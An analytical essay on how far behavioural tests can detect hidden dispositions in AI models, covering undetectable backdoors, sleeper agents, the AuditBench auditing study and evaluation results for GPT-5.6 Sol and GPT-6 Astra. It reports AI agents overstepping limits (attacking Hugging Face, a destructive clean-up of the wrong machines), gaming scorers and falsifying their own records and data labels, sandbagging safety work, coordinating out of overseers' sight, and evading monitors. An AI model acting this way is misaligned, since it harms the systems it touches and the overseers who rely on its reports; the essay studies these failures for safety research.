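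In a simpler version that uses a checksum, a random input has a 1 in 2^n chance of triggering the backdoor. If n is 100, someone who ran a billion random tests a second for a century would almost certainly miss it.

The general theorem covers every training procedure for a classifier, but it has several assumptions:

- Someone malicious trains the model and plants the backdoor on purpose.
- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, though nobody has proved it.
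- The tester has realistic limits on computing time and can only send inputs and read outputs.

The last assumption is important because someone who inspects the model itself may notice the components that check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which even a tester with the complete weights and training data can't detect the backdoor. This result covers only two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer and randomly chosen features, and it requires stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. In these cases, the trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers.

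The paper also distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make an ordinary classifier fail. Anyone can find and exploit an adversarial example, but only someone with the key can use the signature backdoor. Jailbreaks are much more like adversarial examples, so thousands of people could find many jailbreaks in a model without learning anything about whether it has a backdoor of this kind.

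The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable dispositions. Nobody expects a model to acquire a signature scheme by accident. For a developer that trains its own models, the result is mainly a warning about insiders and third-party components. Still, the theorem proves that clean results on behavioural tests can't by themselves rule out every hidden disposition.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. One method adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers, which protects against small changes to the input but not against a trainer who knew how much noise to expect. More training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) gives a way to remove all backdoors if the correct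 answers nearly follow a certain kind of mathematical pattern. That might hold for some classification tasks, but there is no obvious reason a chatbot's answers would fit such a pattern.

### The argument from jailbreaks

The case for treating jailbreaks as evidence about hidden dispositions goes like this:

1. People testing for jailbreaks know what they are looking for.
2. They still miss failures that others find.
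3. People testing for hidden dispositions know neither the trigger nor, often, the behaviour.
4. A search with less information misses more.
5. Therefore testers will miss hidden dispositions more often than they miss jailbreaks.

Premise 1 is mostly true. Premise 2 is also true, but it doesn't distinguish missing one jailbreak from missing the fact that a model can be jailbroken. Testers often miss individual jailbreaks, but UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked, so it never missed that a system had one. For a hidden disposition, the most important question is whether the model has one at all, and finding a single trigger is enough to show that it does.

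How far the evidence carries over therefore depends on how many triggers a disposition has. Suppose testers have a 10% chance of finding any particular trigger. If 100 different inputs would each set off the behaviour, and the chances are independent, testers will almost certainly find at least one:

1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 99.997%

If there is only one trigger, they have a 10% chance. The RSA model is an extreme version of this single-trigger case. A disposition that appears in many ordinary situations is more like the first case.

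Premise 3 is true of the RSA model but only partly true of the agent. Someone who suspects that agents overstep when they get stuck can give one an impossible task and watch what it does. This takes patience but little ingenuity, and could easily be simpler than getting past several classifiers built to stop jailbreaks. Premise 4 is true only if the two searches are otherwise equally hard, which they aren't in this example.

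The conclusion is true for the RSA model, but the jailbreak record doesn't support it. Even testers who had never missed a jailbreak would fail, because they can't factor the number. The record is most relevant to dispositions with a few triggers that testers could produce if they thought of them, because it shows that capable people overlook inputs that seem obvious once someone else has found them.

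*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) pointed out that game-playing systems far better than any human were highly vulnerable to attack, even though safety researchers had often assumed that models would become robust as they became more capable. It argued that the worst-case behaviour of AI systems might therefore keep lagging behind their average behaviour, which would undermine several plans for making AI safe. UK AISI's finding that capability predicted little about robustness fits this argument, although GPT-6 Astra's improvement shows that developers can narrow the gap when they work at it.

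This is decent evidence that models will go on having failures nobody expected, but weaker evidence that those failures will be purposeful. An attacker who beats a game-playing system makes it play badly, whereas the RSA model would skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Skilled misbehaviour is more dangerous, and a system can have many weaknesses that make it perform badly without having any that make it misbehave skilfully.

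### Hostile users, strong searches and leading prompts

One reply is that a jailbreak needs a hostile user, while a hidden disposition matters only if something in deployment triggers it. Testers therefore don't have to consider every possible input. For example, they can ignore misbehavior that only one particular string of a million random letters would trigger.

This is true, and it makes the tester's task smaller, but deployment involves far more conversations than any test. Suppose the trigger arises by chance in one conversation in 100 million. A test with a million realistic conversations has about a 1% chance of including it, while in a product that handles a billion conversations a week, it will arise about ten times a week. Deployment also contains things that testers can't include, such as next year's news. Hostile users still matter too, because anyone who learns the trigger can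 supply it. Hubinger points out that other AI systems might also supply it.

Another reply is that auditors can use jailbreak methods to bring out any hidden disposition in a model, because attackers have used them to get models to do almost anything they aimed for. In Gray Swan's contest on AI agents, for example, attackers achieved every target behaviour.

Auditors can probably use the contestants' search methods when they have a specific suspicion. An auditor who suspects sabotage can search for it as the contestants searched for ways to get a particular rule broken. Without such a suspicion, the auditor has no target. The search also cannot work if the behavior depends on a trigger that nobody can produce.

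A search that can get almost any model to misbehave will also succeed on models that have no hidden disposition, so its success is weak evidence of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aggressive search produces sabotage from 95% of models that are disposed to it in real use and 90% of models that aren't. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the disposition by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Suppose also that a gentler search using realistic situations succeeds on 40% of the first group and 2% of the second. It would miss more than half of the models with the disposition, but each success would multiply the odds by 20.

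This raises the objection that the prompt may have produced the elicited behaviour. If a tester writes a long story about a machine that betrays its owners and asks the model to continue, a betrayal in the next paragraph is weak evidence of what the model would do in actual use. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, at least for models that fit its assumptions.

The objection hardly applies to ordinary jailbreaks. Correct instructions for making a toxin are dangerous even if the prompt that produced them was strange. But an act of sabotage in a made-up scenario does no harm in itself, so it matters only as evidence about what the model would do elsewhere.

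Calling a result an artefact is a claim about C, and testers can check it. They can remove the parts of the prompt that hint at the behaviour and see whether it survives, or run the same prompt on a model they have good reason to trust. They can also check whether anything similar happens in real use. An agent that reads web pages may come across a story about treacherous machines, and if it then behaves treacherously, that is a problem for its operator even though a piece of text caused it.

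### Searching without the trigger

Christiano's proposed answer to the RSA problem was to let testers describe a trigger without producing it. Ordinary adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model against an attacker as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, needs actual inputs that cause bad behaviour. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker may instead offer a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger estimates the risk by taking the description that gives the largest value of

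P(the description comes true in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour | it comes true)

If there is a 5% chance that someone publishes the factors while the model is in use, and the model would then almost certainly turn against its operators, the risk that it does so is about 5%, even if nobody ever factors the number.

Christiano's standard of acceptable behaviour allows honest mistakes. It rules out only behaviour that a model could avoid without becoming much less useful, such as deception. Meeting this standard is a more modest aim than preventing every jailbreak, and seems more realistic.

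The second probability is hard to estimate. A tester can't run the model on an input that doesn't exist, so the estimate has to come from understanding how the model works inside. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without much better tools for this. He would have the overseer treat a model as suspect until its workings are clear enough to show otherwise, so that a model couldn't pass merely by being hard to interpret. This only works if someone can build a model that is both competitive and transparent enough to pass, which he considers the most critical condition.

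Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a related way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe too rare for testers to observe. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. Researchers can calculate this without seeing the action.

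The Alignment Research Center argues that such estimates could expose a deceptive model even if it is extremely good at recognising tests. The model would still sometimes fail to recognise one, so it would be more likely to act catastrophically than an honest model, which is very unlikely to take so complex an action by accident. This argument is plausible for a model that guesses from many small clues whether it is in a test. It is less convincing for the RSA model, which only has to multiply two numbers and would hardly ever get that wrong. The organisation also acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed a baseline that estimates rare events by deliberately oversampling the inputs most likely to cause them.

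## What searches for hidden dispositions have found

Nobody knows what hidden dispositions, if any, an ordinary model has, so researchers can't score a search for them. Instead, they train a model to do something unwanted, give it to auditors who don't know what that is, and count how often the auditors work it out.

### Backdoors and auditing games

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. The paper's full title describes deceptive models "that persist through safety training". If other backdoors also persist, a developer can't assume that further training has removed one it doesn't know about. Later researchers looked inside such models, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues mention probes in *AuditBench* (2026) that detect when a sleeper agent defects. Such probes are useful for monitoring, but they don't solve the problem of finding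 a backdoor, because something still has to trigger it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways its trainers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. With so few teams, the true success rate for similar teams could be anywhere from about 19% to over 99%.

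The game's tools included some that ordinary users don't have. One made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant. This is still a behavioural method because it uses only the model's output, but it requires more control over the input than a chat window gives.

A second game from 2025 tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Black-box access wasn't enough.

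### Fifty-six models with something to hide

To get more than a handful of test cases, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A third is responding to impossible programming problems with code that produces the expected test results, and presenting it as a complete solution.

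The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. At first, many models confessed when asked. The team then trained them to stop by showing them answers with the confessions removed, and in some cases also penalised the confessions. The models then confessed far less often, but they all still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. A developer that trained a model to stop admitting to a fault might accidentally hide the fault without removing it.

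The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were behavioural. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and gave the agent the results. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same techniques without the helper made almost no difference, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where one of these techniques was available, the agent never tried it.

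Other tools read the model's internal activations or altered them while the model was answering. Their value depended on how the team had trained the target:

| How the team planted and hid the behaviour | Tools that use internals, compared with chat alone | Best behavioural tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, confessions removed | 6.7 points better on average | 86.6% success |
| Documents, confessions also penalised | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
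| Conversations, confessions removed | Within one point | Modest gain |
| Conversations, confessions also penalised | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

For the models in the last row, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

An extra tool can do harm by giving the agent false leads. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent also failed to follow up good evidence. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, one tool identified internal features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check whether the model was faking its answers.

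Tools that use a model's internals sometimes made a large difference. Chat alone revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 run out of 16. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language raised this to 14 runs, though two of the behavioural tools reached 15. The team had used this model while developing its tools, so all these scores may be somewhat inflated.

AuditBench is therefore decent evidence that reading a model's internals doesn't yet work better than questioning it well, at least when an AI agent does the auditing. It's weaker evidence about what a skilled person or a more capable agent could do with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may use more of the evidence their tools provide.

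The averages also don't show how much results varied between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When the agent could also read the results of Petri, a program that puts models through staged scenarios, it identified the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41. Trying a different kind of audit may therefore add more than repeating the same kind, much as a new team of jailbreakers can find what the previous team missed.

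### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find in some ways. The agent in AuditBench knew there was something to find. The team had also added each behaviour through brief, narrow training, which changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internals. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. And none of the 14 behaviours depends on a trigger that testers can't produce, like the one in the RSA thought experiment.

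The scoring was also generous. A run could count as successful even if most of its ten guesses were wrong. The team could identify the right guess because it knew the answer, but a real auditor would have no answer to check the guesses against.

In another way, planted behaviours may be harder to find, because the team trained its models specifically not to reveal them. A tendency that arises by itself may come with no such training. Some models might describe it openly if asked, as many of the AuditBench models at first described their planted behaviours.

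OpenAI has a small test that uses no deliberately planted problems. In six of the tasks it used to evaluate GPT-5.6, a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments at the company, without a hint of what to look for. This is closer to a real audit, but the tasks can only include problems that somebody at OpenAI had already found.

### The attack on Hugging Face

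The best-documented unplanted case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four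 private code repositories. Agents had shown the same tendency in earlier runs in May and June, when they used the shared repository to leave each other messages, reach the internet without permission and gain administrator access.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Because they describe these agents as often unreliable, their counts are best treated as estimates.

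People at OpenAI noticed several of the earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' activity put the repository out of service on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

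OpenAI's formal tests had also shown a related tendency. The GPT-5.6 system card, published on 9 July, reported that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. However, an internal research model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the results for Sol are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI could have predicted.

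OpenAI had seen the behaviour but hadn't realised how serious it could become. Low rates were probably a poor guide to the danger because there were so many agents. If one agent in 1,000 tries to get round its restrictions, a run of 30,000 agents will contain about 30 that do.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours. A test that runs each agent separately can measure how often an agent starts something like this, but not how many others would join in.

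The agents also looked into altering the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got their answers. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it on a small scale. An auditor who relies on transcripts therefore needs a separate record to check them against.

### The honeypot test

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to find out whether its models would do something similar again. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second copy of the answer in a nearby part of the test system that the agent had no permission to attack. This decoy, or honeypot, was much easier to break into than the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did,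 and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately. (OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test, perhaps at other levels of reasoning effort.)

OpenAI says it didn't create honeypot training exercises to prepare Astra for this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, Astra's restraint carried over to a situation its training hadn't specifically covered. Astra also did better than Sol on a test with a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions, while Sol engaged in 84% and followed them in 52%.

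But OpenAI warns that the zero result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real use. The honeypot test covered just two planted services, in unusually difficult hacking challenges.

UK AISI's results show why this warning matters. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Its actions included trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

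A clear instruction prevented nearly all of these attacks, but not every operator will think to give one. Both tests involved hard hacking problems and a tempting route outside the assigned task, yet the honeypot test found no attacks and the other found dozens. Anyone who had seen only the honeypot result would probably have expected far fewer attacks in the other test.

The number of runs can matter as much as the design of the test. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo Research had run Astra only 100 times as well, the chance of seeing no falsification at all would have been

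(1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 84%

Astra would still have looked much better than Sol, which it was. But readers would probably have concluded that it didn't falsify labels.

### When a model recognises the test

A test that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Apollo Research looked for signs of this in the reasoning that Astra writes before it acts. At the lower of the two effort settings it reported, references to being tested appeared in the reasoning in 41.1% of samples for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo Research had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it gave no figure for that model.

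Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the rate of evaluation awareness was high and testing lasted only three days.

How much awareness weakens a test depends on how often the model recognises one. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 5% of some kind of situation, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of its tests, the chance that 100 runs all come out clean is

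(1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))^100

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of 100 clean runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Half | 8% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model that recognised a random half of its tests would still usually be caught if testers ran them often enough, so awareness at the rates Apollo Research reported needn't ruin a test.

However, those rates include only the cases where the model wrote down its suspicion, and it may recognise other tests without doing so. It may also be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most, because a scenario that gives a model an easy chance to do something terrible can look staged.

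OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use of its models, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and let Astra and Sol continue from there with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions and Sol received 73. When another model had to say which of two continuations was the real one, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, so the simulations were fairly convincing. (Perfect imitations would score 50%.)

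Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown signs of it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, slightly more than the 53% reduction across all the tasks. This is good evidence that the awareness the models expressed doesn't explain Astra's improvement, though Astra may have recognised some tests without saying so in its reasoning.

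Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's hacking scenarios were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they weren't real, those 60 attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results, but it noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they overstepped. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could therefore still attack real targets by mistake.

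### Where behaviour wasn't enough

Jailbreak testers have almost always found what they were looking for, so their record says little about what a failed search is worth. AuditBench fills part of this gap. On the hardest models, the agent failed in nearly four runs out of five, even though it knew that each model had a planted behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a disposition this hard to find, and a single audit of this kind then finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the auditor should lower that estimate only to about 8%:

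0.1 × 0.78 ÷ (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

More audits would help, but only if they had a reasonable chance of finding what the first one missed.

Behaviour was least informative about sandbagging, because a model that fails a question on purpose may give the same wrong answer as one that can't solve it. Auditors need other evidence of what the model can do or why it answered as it did.

At OpenAI, that evidence has come largely from the model's written reasoning, a source that is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra has more control over its content. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, Astra could do so even against monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

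These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage when it had the model assist with AI safety research. In November 2026, however, OpenAI reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety tasks, such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this, according to *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026).

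In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals did worse than plain conversation on the models that were hardest to catch by conversation, even though these tools don't depend on what the model writes. For now, auditors have no reliable method for cases where a model's answers and reasoning both show no sign of a hidden disposition.
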